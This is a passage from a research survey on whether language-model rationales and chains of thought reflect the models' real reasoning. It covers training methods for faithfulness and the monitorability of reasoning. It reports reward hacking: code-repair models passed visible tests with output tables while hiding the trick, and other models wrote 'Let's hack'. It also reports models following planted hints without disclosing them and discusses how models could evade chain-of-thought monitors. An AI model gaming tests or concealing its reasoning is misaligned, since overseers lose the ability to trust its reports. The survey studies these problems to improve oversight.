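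*Logic-LM* (2023), which also sends a translated problem to a solver, claims that the reasoning is faithful as long as the translation is correct. That condition seems unnecessary, since code that adds 3 cars instead of 2 is still an accurate record of how the system got its wrong total.

### When the first model solves the problem anyway

Reasoning models write a long trace before they write the program, so researchers can check whether they work out the answer first. In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,000 traces from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B. They told the models to translate scheduling, logic-grid and block-stacking problems into code and leave the solving to the program. A language model labeled the traces, and its labels matched reference labels in at least 90% of cases.

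In 85% of the traces, the model did some of the solving itself by trying out or eliminating possible values. In 77%, it wrote out a complete answer before writing the program. For example, if the task is to seat Ann, Bob and Cy in three chairs, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in the first chair, the model should write code that searches for an arrangement, but it often finds one itself in its trace.

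This effort was usually wasted, because the program then searched independently. But of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 (9%) took at least part of the answer from the trace. In 88 of these, the model had written some of its decisions into the code. Another 28 searched in an order that led them to the model's answer, and 47 printed an answer they had not computed.

A program that prints "Ann 1, Bob 2, Cy 3" meets the formal requirement of Faithful CoT because the answer comes entirely from running the code. But the code contains no reason for the arrangement, and the solver doesn't check it. When the answer in the trace was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed it were correct, compared with 32% of the 84 programs that searched independently. When the trace's answer was correct, nobody could distinguish the two kinds of program by checking their outputs.

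These models were prompted, not fine-tuned on human rationales. Their results show that a strict pipeline can satisfy its guarantee while the first model makes the decision, as Wiegreffe and colleagues had argued on general grounds. But agreement between trace and program is not enough to identify such cases. When Amonkar and colleagues compared complete answers, 88% of the independent programs printed exactly the answer in the trace, as we would expect if both were usually correct.

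Amonkar and colleagues also reduced this behavior by 97%, with no loss of accuracy, by hiding the problem's values behind placeholders and supplying them only when the program ran. In a scheduling problem, for example, the model cannot choose a meeting time in advance because it doesn't know when anyone is free. Warning the models not to solve the problem reduced the behavior by only about a quarter. Using placeholders closes the gap in the pipeline's guarantee much more effectively than only hiding the question from the second stage, but it works only if the structure of a problem can be separated from its details.

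### Markovian training

*Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling* (Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues, 2024) applied the strict restriction to reasoning in ordinary language. A model writes a rationale from the question, then has to answer from the rationale alone, without seeing the question. In a "Markovian" process, the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the text of the rationale.

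Viteri and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B by reinforcement learning, without human rationales. The reward was

R = ln π(answer | rationale) − ln π′(answer | rationale′)

where π is the model in training, π′ is a frozen copy of the original, and rationale′ is what the original wrote for the same question. If the new rationale gives the correct answer a probability of 0.8 and the old one gave it 0.2, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. A penalty discourages text that the original model would have been unlikely to write, which makes a private code harder to develop. The researchers trained a second version in the same way but let it see the question when it answered.

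| Task | Before training | Rationale only | Rationale and question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Mean | 19.2% | 66.6% | 70.2% |

The restriction lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 points, or 1.2 points if MMLU is excluded. The 6-point loss on GSM8K may come more from the training method than from the restriction, because a simpler version of the method that also hid the question reached 62.2%. The improvements over the original model are less informative. That model scored 21.4% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four choices, so it must have had trouble with the format as well as the questions.

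Training changed the rationales for addition. The original model listed the numbers and then wrote an incorrect total, while the trained model added them one at a time, writing 6 + 89 = 95, then 95 + 38 = 133, and so on. Anyone can check these steps, and a model that gets only 1% of the totals right without them probably couldn't have found the answer before writing them.

Viteri and colleagues extend this argument to the other tasks because they think the model cannot reliably work out the answer while reading the question. This is much less convincing for school science. Lanham and colleagues' assistant, a different model, answered nearly all the ARC-Easy questions correctly without written reasoning. ARC-Challenge is harder, but a capable model probably knows many of its answers immediately too. It could then put the answer in its rationale, and the second stage would only have to find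 it there.

The researchers' tests do not rule this out. When they damaged the rationales, the restricted model lost more accuracy than the other version on every task except addition, and the extra loss was largest on ARC-Challenge, at 25.0 points. But the restricted model sees only the rationale, not the question, so damage to a stated answer would hurt its accuracy just as much as damage to an argument. The researchers also found that Llama's trained rationales on GSM8K helped other models predict the answers, including the much weaker GPT-2. This is good evidence against a private code, but GPT-2 can also copy a number from the end of a rationale.

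Viteri and colleagues concede that the model could reach its answer while reading the question and write the reasoning afterwards. They claim only that the rationale is sufficient for the answer, which their design ensures.

### Where a strict pipeline is worth using

A strict pipeline is most promising when the first model cannot work out the answer without the rationale, as in long addition and scheduling. On such problems, hiding the question reduces accuracy little or not at all, the steps are easy to check, and developers can sometimes withhold the values so that the first model has no answer to pass on. However, a solver can only handle problems that can be written in a formal language. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that small translation errors can severely affect the result, that translation can lose information needed for the answer, and that the solver's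 search can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

When the input already contains the evidence, as in classifying a review or a pair of sentences, a short text can usually include everything the second model needs. Many users would accept the 1.8-point loss on e-SNLI. But in these tasks the first model can often choose a label from a superficial cue, so the guarantee is little help in explaining why it chose that label.

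Commonsense and general knowledge questions have the least to gain. The losses of about 16 points on CoS-E come from small models and flawed rationales, so a larger model with better training data would probably lose less. The results on ARC-Challenge suggest that the loss can disappear. However, a model good enough to avoid the loss is also more likely to have computed the answer before it writes anything. Its rationale would still produce the final answer, as the design requires, but the model might have written the rationale to support that answer.

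## Can training make a single model's explanations faithful?

Strict pipelines reduce accuracy on many tasks, and training a model to imitate human rationales does not reward it for describing its own reasoning. Researchers have therefore tried other rewards when training a single self-rationalizing model. Some methods reward explanations that help an observer predict the model, others answers that change with the rationale, and others correct statements about what would change the answer.

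### Rewarding explanations that help an observer

After measuring LAS, Hase and colleagues tried to raise it by training. LAS counts each of the simulator's predictions as right or wrong, so it is not differentiable and cannot be used directly as a training loss. They put a simulator inside the training process, used a substitute loss, and described the setup as a game between agents with a shared goal. The agents succeed when the simulator uses the explanation to predict the task model's answer, but they incur a penalty if the explanation only restates that answer.

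This improved LAS in some settings, but the original scores varied so much between training runs that a modest gain is weak evidence that the game worked.

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also trained with a simulator, but had it predict the model's answer to a changed question. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, and three Qwen3 models with up to 235 billion parameters. The training data came from the models' own reasoning, not from human rationales. Training on cues works as follows:

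1. The researchers insert a cue into a question, such as a claimed expert opinion. The counterfactual input is the same question without the cue.
2. The model reasons and answers both versions.
3. The simulator reads the cued question with the model's reasoning and answer. It then predicts the model's answer to the version without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if this prediction is right.
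4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its own reasoning to state that the cue influenced it. It has up to 10 attempts, and the researchers keep a new version only if the simulator then predicts correctly.
5. The researchers fine-tune the model to write the faithful reasoning and avoid the unfaithful reasoning. They repeat the process for up to six rounds.

The loss for a question x is

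L = −R · log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λ · R · log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

Here r⁺ and y⁺ are the reasoning and answer in the faithful example, and r⁻ and y⁻ are the reasoning and answer in the unfaithful one. The first term makes the faithful example more likely and the second makes the unfaithful one less likely, with λ = 0.4. The weight R depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with a prediction from the answer alone. The constant ε keeps the logarithm finite.

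This loss does not penalize the model for following cues. The model can keep deferring to professors as long as its reasoning shows when it does.

To measure success, Hase and Potts treated the simulator as a monitor that should detect when a cue changed the answer. Recall is the share of changed answers that it detects, and specificity is the share of unchanged answers that it correctly leaves alone. Their main score combines the two:

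G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

If cues seldom worked, a monitor that never reported any influence would have high accuracy, but its recall and G-mean would be 0.

For gpt-oss-120b, G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. The paper's headline gain of 35 "accuracy points" is also in G-mean, not ordinary accuracy. On SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. The low false alarm rate means the model had not just learned to attribute its answers to every cue it was given. A monitor that read only the answers did about as well before training as after, so the improvement came from the reasoning.

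In one example, a woman asks whether it was wrong to eat the donut her husband was saving, and the prompt adds that the user thinks the answer is no. Before training, the model called the act minor and answered no, without giving the user's opinion as a reason. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, but wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still answered no. A reader of the second explanation can tell that the model would have answered yes without the user's opinion.

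Prompting was much less effective than training. On exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, the best prompts or settings left G-mean 25 points below that of the trained Qwen model and 35 points below that of the trained gpt-oss model. More reasoning effort did not help gpt-oss. Rewriting also worked better than reinforcement learning with the same simulator. Rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten. On unfamiliar cues, rewriting reached 81% and reinforcement learning about 67%. Reinforcement learning lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting barely changed it, at 133.

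The results were much weaker when Hase and Potts replaced cues with more general changes to the question, with simulator accuracy rising by about 2 points. A language model wrote related questions, for example by asking about a different substance or changing "most" to "least". Hase and Potts kept only questions where the simulator and the model disagreed, so that the simulator would need the explanation.

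Even this small gain did not always come from better reasoning. On SNLI and one ethics dataset, the benefit of reading the reasoning rose from 1.5 points to 2.4 and 3 points. On another ethics dataset and on legal questions, the model's answers just became more consistent, which made them easier to predict without any explanation. There was no improvement on MMLU.

The method also helped little with cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking one choice as incorrect. For the largest Qwen model, G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues favoring an answer but only from 53% to 57% on these dissuading cues. The dissuading cues changed 18% of answers, nearly as many as the others (22%), so the model still had ample influence to report. Hase and Potts suggest that language models' trouble with negation may be the cause.

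### Rewarding answers that follow the rationale

Another approach is to train the model so that its answer depends more on the explanation it writes. PINTO and FRODO did this for systems with two models. In *SCOTT*, Wang and colleagues did it for a single T5 student, using a prompted 20-billion-parameter model as the teacher.

They first tried to improve the teacher's rationales. Asked to explain why someone with back pain would not enjoy picking strawberries, the teacher wrote, "The back is a part of the body. The back is not a fruit." To avoid such text, they chose each token t by the score

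log P(t | a*) + log [P(t | a*) / P(t | a′)]

where a* is the correct answer and a′ is a wrong answer or a blank. Both probabilities also depend on the question and the preceding text. The second term favors tokens that become more likely when the teacher knows the correct answer, so generic remarks score lower. With a wrong answer as a′, the teacher wrote that the spine supports the body and that someone with back pain could not pick strawberries. People judged that 63% of these rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% of the ordinary ones.

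They then had the teacher write rationales for wrong answers too, and added a counterfactual loss, similar to FRODO's, that trains the student to give the wrong answer when the rationale supports it. The student can't reduce this loss by memorizing which answer goes with each question. But a keyword in the input marks each example as factual or counterfactual, so the student could learn to follow rationales mainly in the counterfactual case.

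Wang and colleagues replaced half of each rationale's tokens at random to check whether the students used their rationales. A student fine-tuned on human rationales lost as little as 1.1 points of accuracy on CommonsenseQA. This is one of the few such tests on a model trained with human rationales, and it suggests the student made little use of its rationales. SCOTT's students lost more accuracy when their rationales were damaged and gained more when they received better ones. However, the better rationales came from a teacher that knew the correct answer, so a student could have benefited just by copying that answer from the rationale.

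The distilled students had similar accuracy, though the one trained on human rationales was slightly more accurate. Larger students were more accurate but scored lower on the unadjusted version of LAS. Wang and colleagues think the scores were lower because larger models are better at answering without the rationale.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, combined a similar loss with a restriction on what the model can see when it answers. They used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and training examples from a larger DeepSeek model. Each question z, with its reasoning x and correct answer y, produced four training examples:

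| Training input | Change | What the model learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| z | None | The reasoning x and the answer y |
| z, x′ | The reasoning leads to a wrong answer y′ | y′ |
| z′, x | The question contains a misleading cue | y |
| x only | The question is missing | y |

The training loss is the sum of the losses for the four kinds of example. On the last three kinds, the model learns only to write the answer, so it does not learn to produce the false reasoning.

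After the model finishes reasoning, an attention mask stops its answer tokens from attending directly to the question. The answer tokens can still attend to the reasoning tokens and their internal states. Unlike in a strict pipeline, those states may carry information about the question that the reasoning text does not, because they formed while the model had access to the question. CASE performed better with the mask than with the question deleted altogether.

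The study's overall faithfulness score is the geometric mean of four results. Three measure how often the answer changes when researchers cut the reasoning short or replace it with filler or false reasoning. The fourth measures how often the answer stays the same when they replace the question but keep the reasoning. CASE had the highest score in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, with an average relative gain of 37% over the best competing method in each. Its average accuracy was 74.88%, compared with an average of 74.80% for the most accurate competitor in each combination.

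Most of the improvement seems to come from the mask and not from training. For Llama-3.1-8B on school science questions (ARC-Easy), the overall scores were:

| Version | Faithfulness score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.165 | 92.2% |
| Training only | 0.217 | 94.6% |
| Mask only | 0.627 | 93.4% |
| Training and mask | 0.646 | 94.4% |

The mask directly affects what the tests measure. When the researchers changed the question but kept the reasoning, the full system's answer changed in only 0.2% of cases, compared with 35.8% for the original model. This is good evidence that the answer depends on the written reasoning, although the model may only be copying an answer stated there.

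On StrategyQA, the mask cannot hide the statement that the model is judging. There, changing the question altered the answer more often for CASE (48.0%) than for the original Llama model (38.2%), so the training had not taught the model to ignore the part of the question it could still see.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, kept the question visible and changed only how reinforcement learning calculates updates to the model's weights. The model writes its reasoning and answer as usual and receives the usual reward for a correct answer, so the method needs no simulator or judge.

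They tried four changes. One blocks attention from the answer to the question during the update, and another blocks only the training signal along that path. A third, FACT, disturbs the model's internal representation of the question so that the question is a less reliable guide to the answer. The fourth, CoT Gradient, restricts which tokens can directly change the weights. It replaces a layer's ordinary calculation, XW + b, with

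(X ⊙ m)W + (X ⊙ (1 − m)) · sg(W) + b

Each row of X represents a token, m is 1 for reasoning tokens and 0 for all others, and ⊙ keeps or removes rows accordingly. The term sg(W) has the same value as the weights W but blocks updates to them. The layer's output is therefore unchanged, but only reasoning tokens contribute directly to the update of W.

Jia and colleagues first trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses while rarely mentioning them. All four changes made the guess appear more often in the reasoning. This measure is crude because reasoning that reaches the right answer will contain the professor's number whenever the guess is right. But when the researchers altered the guess separately in the prompt and in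 the reasoning, the ordinary model became more sensitive to the prompt, while CoT Gradient and the two blocking methods generally kept the influence of the reasoning at least as strong. CoT Gradient also made the model more accurate when the guess was wrong.

In a second task, 4-billion-parameter Gemma models had to repair faulty code, and their reward depended on tests they could see. The models learned to write tables of the expected outputs instead of fixing the code. They passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, they almost never disclosed this trick in their reasoning, and blocking only the training signal did not help. With the other three methods, the models disclosed it much more often but still cheated.

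Disclosure like this helps a monitor, but it shows that faithful reasoning and good behavior are separate goals. The evidence for the study's more general measures of faithfulness is limited. Jia and colleagues chose those measures partly because they correctly ranked two models, one that acknowledged hints in 89.4% of relevant cases and one that did so in 54.3%.

### Rewarding accurate self-description

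Researchers can also train a model to say how its answer would change if the question were different. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen3-8B in *Introspective Coupling*. They ran the model on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint and recorded both answers. They then trained it to state whether its answer would change without the hint and, if so, to what. These replies follow a template and involve no chain of thought, so they are much simpler than free-text rationales.

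The training itself can change how the model answers, which makes the recorded labels out of date. Guo and colleagues limited this with a second loss:

L = −log p(label | question about the hint) + λ · KL(original answers ‖ current answers)

The KL term measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from the original model's, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes this drift. Some drift remained, so the researchers could compare the model's descriptions with both its original and current behavior.

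The model's descriptions matched its current behavior better than its old behavior, even though every label described the old behavior. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. Where the old and current behavior differed, the model described its current behavior correctly in 79% of cases on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgments, and 63% on refusals of requests.

Coupling occurred only under some conditions. Without the second loss, the descriptions matched the old behavior better. With hints, coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005. In another experiment, the researchers continually relabeled the data so that a fixed share of the labels matched the model's current behavior and the rest were random errors. Coupling appeared when at least 70% of the labels matched and disappeared at 60% or below.

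The 70% threshold is not universal. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen entirely on labels describing a Llama model, coupling still appeared, although the two models' labels agreed on only 53% of examples. However, 69% of self-descriptions were correct, compared with 88%. Errors that follow a pattern may do less harm than random ones. Changing the learning rate also gave evidence against the idea that agreement with current behavior is what matters, and the researchers concluded that coupling may require several factors.

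They used activation patching to test whether the answers and the descriptions depend on the same internal states. They took two questions with the same hint, only one of which the model would answer differently without it. They copied the model's state from one question to the other, at one layer and token at a time, and measured the effect as

NLD = (patched score − target score) / (source score − target score)

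NLD is 0 if the copied state has no effect and 1 if it fully reproduces the source question's output. The researchers calculated it separately for the model's answer and for its description of what would happen without the hint. Across all layers and tokens, the two values had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without the second loss.

This is much better evidence of a shared cause than similar wording would be, and it may have a simple explanation. A model can say what it would answer without a hint by answering the question while ignoring the hint. Any change in how it answers would then automatically carry over to its description. The description would still be accurate self-knowledge, but this method would not help with questions the model can't resolve by answering again, such as which of several considerations mattered most.

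The same explanation would fit another of their results. They trained the model to answer nonsense questions, without labels describing its behavior on them. In 90.5% of cases, the model could then say how its answers would change without the hint. For nonsense questions it had never seen, it could do so in 79.8% of cases. A model that had not learned to answer the nonsense questions could predict these answers only at chance.

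Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, studied whether learning one kind of explanation improves others. They used versions of Llama 2 that already followed instructions, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, on three text classification tasks. To find the most important word in an input x, they replaced each word w with a blank marker and measured how much the probability of the model's prediction ŷ fell:

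I(w) = p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x without w)

They used the word with the largest effect on the model's prediction to build explanations in three styles. For "I hate waking up early", the model could name the word "hate", rewrite the sentence with that word blanked out, or rewrite it as "I love waking up early" to reverse the prediction. An explanation counted as faithful if editing the input accordingly changed the model's prediction.

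Training raised this score in 15 of 18 combinations of model, task and style. For the larger model on sentiment classification, it rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for naming the word, from 11.0% to 20.4% for blanking it out and from 30.3% to 59.5% for reversing the prediction. These scores are low partly because there is often no single word whose removal would change the prediction.

Learning one style of explanation often improved the others. For example, a model trained only to name the important word became better at rewriting sentences to reverse its prediction. Only the gains in naming words transferred reliably to other classification tasks. A model trained on sentiment gained 7.2 points on sentence pairs and 4.4 points on news topics.

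But the scores may overstate the improvement. Doi and colleagues report no significant loss of classification accuracy, yet the larger model's accuracy on SNLI fell from 81.4% to between 65.3% and 70.3% after training on explanations. If training made its predictions less stable, editing almost any word would change them more often. Measuring how often removing random words changes the predictions, before and after training, would show how much of the gain came from better explanations.

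### Do the gains go beyond familiar cues?

The table compares the methods introduced since 2023.

| Method | What training rewards | Test | Gain | Accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual Simulation Training, Hase and Potts | A simulator's correct prediction for a changed question | G-mean on cues; simulator accuracy on related questions | 31 to 48 points; about 2 points | Usually 1 to 2 points lower | To new cues and datasets, but not between cues and related questions |
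| SCOTT, Wang and colleagues | An answer that follows the rationale, right or wrong | Damaged and improved rationales | Stronger effects on the answer | Similar to other students | Tested on the training tasks |
| CASE, Wang and colleagues | An answer that follows the reasoning, plus a mask | Four intervention tests | 37% relative gain | Nearly equal to the best competitors | To other datasets, probably because of the mask |
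| CoT Gradient, Jia and colleagues | Correct answers, with updates through reasoning tokens | Disclosure of hints and shortcuts | Much more disclosure | No loss on mathematics | To hints absent from training |
| Introspective coupling, Guo and colleagues | Correct statements about the effect of removing a cue | Match with current behavior | Current behavior described correctly in 63% to 82% of disagreements | Training held answers near the original | To new behavior, with the same kind of cue |
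| Word-based explanations, Doi and colleagues | Naming or editing the most influential word | Whether the edit changes the prediction | 9 to 29 points on sentiment (larger model) | 11 to 16 points lower on SNLI (larger model) | Across styles; across tasks mainly for naming words |

The main objection to these results is that the models may have learned to disclose familiar cues without becoming better at explaining themselves in general. A model trained on professors' opinions and leaked answer keys could learn to mention such cues in its reasoning whenever they conflict with its own view. That habit would be useful, but it would not help the model disclose the influence of an unusual word or a patient's sex.

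The results of Counterfactual Simulation Training fit this objection fairly well. Training on six kinds of cue helped with six others, and training a smaller gpt-oss model on MMLU raised G-mean by 28 to 47 points on three other datasets. But the new cues were still attempts to persuade the model of an answer. Training on cues did not help with related questions, training on related questions did not help with cues, and there was little benefit on cues that dissuade the model from an answer. Hase and Potts conclude that such training may need a wide variety of data.

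CASE's transfer results are weak evidence of what its model learned. After training on StrategyQA, Llama scored 0.614 on ARC-Easy with the mask, slightly below the 0.627 it scored with the mask and no training.

Jia and colleagues have better evidence against the objection. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ordinary mathematics problems without hints, so it could not have learned to disclose hints from that data. They then added wrong hints during testing. Ordinary reinforcement learning made the model less likely to disclose that it had followed a hint. With CoT Gradient, explicit disclosure remained stable, and the hint appeared at least implicitly in about 90% of the cases where the model followed it. Both methods produced the same accuracy without hints and the same rate of following wrong hints. However, CoT Gradient may mostly have preserved disclosure that ordinary training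 reduces, and the test still used planted hints.

A harder test would start from behavior that nobody planted, such as a model repeatedly misreading a short function because its parameters have misleading names. An AI agent can look for such behavior in replies to ordinary prompts, edit the prompts until it finds the cause, and turn the results into training data. Early results are mixed, but models trained this way to predict whether an edit would change their behavior also became better at predicting the effects of hints, which their training had not targeted. This is broader transfer than from one cue to another. Whether it is the first transfer to a new task depends on what counts as new, since Doi and colleagues had already found some transfer between classification tasks.

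The gains were much less consistent when the models explained their behavior in their own words, as they would in a rationale. Their explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. Predicting the effect of a specified edit is also easier than explaining, because someone else has already suggested the possible cause.

These experiments also raise doubts about whether the models were using any internal information. When researchers trained a different model on the same records, it predicted the first model's behavior just as well. Other work, using hints, has found that models predict their own behavior better than other models do, so the question remains open. Guo and colleagues show that a model's descriptions can change along with its behavior without new labels, which memorized records alone cannot easily explain. But each of their models learned about a single kind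 of cue, and a developer usually wants an explanation when the cause is unknown.

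## When does it matter that a stated reason is the real one?

An unfaithful rationale can be harmless or dangerous, depending on what people use it for. They may use it to check an answer, correct a model by editing its reasoning, predict how the model will behave on new cases, or catch misconduct.

### A rejected loan

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and outputs the explanation, "Debt payments take up 38% of the applicant's income, which is too much." The figure is right, but if someone changes only the applicant's postcode, the model approves the loan. The postcode affected the decision but is missing from the explanation.

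A loan officer checking a model's decision may not need to know whether the stated reason is the real one. If the bank's policy is to reject anyone whose payments exceed 35% of income, the officer can look up the figures and confirm that the rejection was correct, however the model reached it. Similarly, if every step of a mathematical proof is valid, the theorem is true, even if the model recognized the theorem from its training data and constructed the proof afterwards. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical version of this argument, with reservations. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but explain it with textbook knowledge, which a doctor could still use to verify the diagnosis.

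Most lending decisions involve judgment, though. Heavy debt counts against an applicant, but a secure job or valuable collateral might outweigh it. The officer could confirm the 38% figure and still not know whether the bank should have rejected the loan. A reader can safely ignore where an argument came from only if the argument is enough to establish the answer.

Now suppose the applicant has paid off one of the debts, so the correct figure is 24%. The officer edits the rationale and has the model answer again. This can work only if the answer depends on the rationale, which rules out predict-first models. But the rationale doesn't have to be complete. Barez and colleagues point out that changing a model's reasoning can change its answer even if the reasoning omits other influences. The corrected rationale might lead the model to approve this loan while the postcode continues to affect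 other applicants.

The bank may also want to predict the model's decisions on next year's applications. For this, the stated reasons must support accurate predictions, but they need not have caused the decisions. Suppose 10% of applicants live in postcodes that the model treats unfavorably. An observer who relies on the stated reasons correctly predicts 60% of the decisions about these applicants and 95% of the rest, or 91.5% overall. If the bank expands into a region where half of the applicants live in these postcodes, the observer's accuracy falls to 77.5%, even though neither the model nor the way it explains its decisions has changed.

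An auditor looking for discrimination needs to know whether postcode affected the decisions, but the rationale leaves postcode out. The auditor could test this without an explanation by rerunning the applications with different postcodes. Rationales may suggest other factors to test, but if they omit a factor, that is not evidence that it had no effect.

Monitoring for misconduct is less demanding in one respect, because a monitor doesn't need a full explanation of the AI's reasoning. If an AI agent is about to send the bank's money to the wrong account, one incriminating sentence is enough. But that sentence has to appear when there is misconduct.

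### Explaining a model and overseeing it

Barez and colleagues argue against treating a chain of thought as an explanation of a model without further verification. They call a chain of thought faithful only if its steps are sound, the answer depends on them, and they include all the relevant causes of the answer. In a sample of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought, they estimated that 244 presented these as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher among papers on medicine (16 of 42) and autonomous systems (17 of 27).

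People who doubt that models' stated reasons are the real ones get their best evidence from cases where researchers knew what the explanation had left out. Anthropic researchers inserted hints into questions for two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers traced the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an ordinary assistant rather than a reasoning model, as it added 36 and 59. It relied partly on features that work like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying.

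Carrying does give 95, so that description works for checking the answer, but it would not help anyone predict which sums the model gets wrong.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) accepts that chains of thought are incomplete but argues that reading them is still a valuable layer of oversight. It cites reasoning models that exploited flaws in their training tasks and openly wrote things like "Let's hack". Researchers have also used reasoning traces to find faults in their own evaluations, such as models noticing they were being tested.

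There is also reason to expect a model's written reasoning to provide useful evidence on hard tasks. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers in order. A result from a late layer can return to the early layers only if the model writes a token and then reads it, so any calculation with enough successive steps must pass through the text. People may not understand that text, but models learn from human writing and tend to use words in the ordinary way.

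Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model needing to reason in writing and merely tending to do so. If a model can complete a task without writing anything, the incriminating part of its reasoning may never appear, so a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety. They acknowledge that some dangerous actions may require little reasoning, and that fewer tasks will require written reasoning as models do more reasoning internally. Barez and colleagues allow that a chain of thought may be part of the computation on complex tasks, and they recommend assessing it task by task.

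The two positions are therefore closer than the papers' titles suggest, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both. In the loan example, Barez and colleagues are right that the rationale does not explain the decision. Korbak and colleagues focus mainly on agents whose misconduct requires planning, where even partial evidence can be valuable.

Their argument is much weaker for models fine-tuned on human rationales. Developers of reasoning models typically reward the final answer and leave the reasoning largely unsupervised, so the reasoning can contain things the model would not write in an answer. Fine-tuning on human rationales directly trains how the reasoning is worded, and Korbak and colleagues list direct supervision among the practices that could make reasoning less informative.

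Reasoning can fail a cue test without being made up. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, more than half of some models' chains of thought that failed a cue test counted as faithful on other tests. The bank's auditor would still need to know about the postcode.

Some researchers now measure monitorability instead of faithfulness. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) has a language model grade reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These grades are easy to collect, but an invented argument could score well on both, so they are better suited to tracking changes in a model's writing than to establishing why it gave an answer.

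### Is predictive value enough?

Mayne and colleagues argue that researchers should care whether explanations are accurate "regardless of causality". They accept that explanations tend to be more faithful when the answer depends on them, but think relying on this is unsustainable. As models improve, they will do more of their reasoning before they write anything, and their explanations will have less effect on their answers. If faithfulness required causal dependence, fewer and fewer explanations could be faithful.

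They present substantial evidence that explanations have predictive value. Explanations improved predictions for all 18 prompted models in their study, and Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when predictors read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

The claim that recent models ignore planted cues now looks overstated. In later experiments, all 30 models tested sometimes followed incorrect hints, although newer Claude models did so less often than older ones.

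Predictive value is the right standard for the bank's forecast of next year's decisions. It can also serve an audit if the auditor chooses the right cases. Mayne and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that claims not to consider gender or race. An observer who believed this would predict the same decision for an otherwise identical applicant of another gender, and a different decision would show that the claim is false. But the auditor has to suspect in advance that gender affects the decisions. Predictive value averaged over ordinary applications could hide the problem, as the postcode example shows.

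Correcting a model by editing its reasoning works only if the model's behavior causally depends on that reasoning. It isn't enough for the reasoning to predict the behavior. Dependence also matters for monitoring, because a model that needs to write out its plan has less opportunity to omit it. If the model doesn't need to write out its plan, monitoring relies on its habit of doing so, which an incentive to conceal something might override.

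Models can do more computation without writing it out, but developers partly control how much. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, reports that part of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses a looped design. A block of layers receives its own output as input several times, which allows more steps of computation before the model writes a token. This weakens the argument that long calculations must pass through the text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. He expected monitoring to become harder anyway, for reasons unrelated to the architecture.

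OpenAI researchers gave some of those reasons in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). They found that better pretraining improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over what they write in their reasoning. They concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

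Both measures are indirect. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine that summarized the study, models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors. The magazine also describes earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with long reasoning sometimes matched a stronger model with short reasoning. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power, so developers can sometimes get more legible reasoning by using more computing power.

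They may also be able to train for it. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a method that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output. It uses mutual information, which for reasoning R and output Y is

I(R; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the reasoning. The method improved monitorability in three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor. In other models, it made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer and helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

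This is evidence against the view that dependence on written reasoning must steadily weaken. However, mutual information is also high when the reasoning just states the answer. Label leakage causes the same problem for simulatability. Training for high mutual information would not necessarily reward the loan model for mentioning the postcode. Training models to disclose cues addresses that omission more directly, but so far it has worked best on cues similar to those in the training data.

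### How OpenAI treats written reasoning

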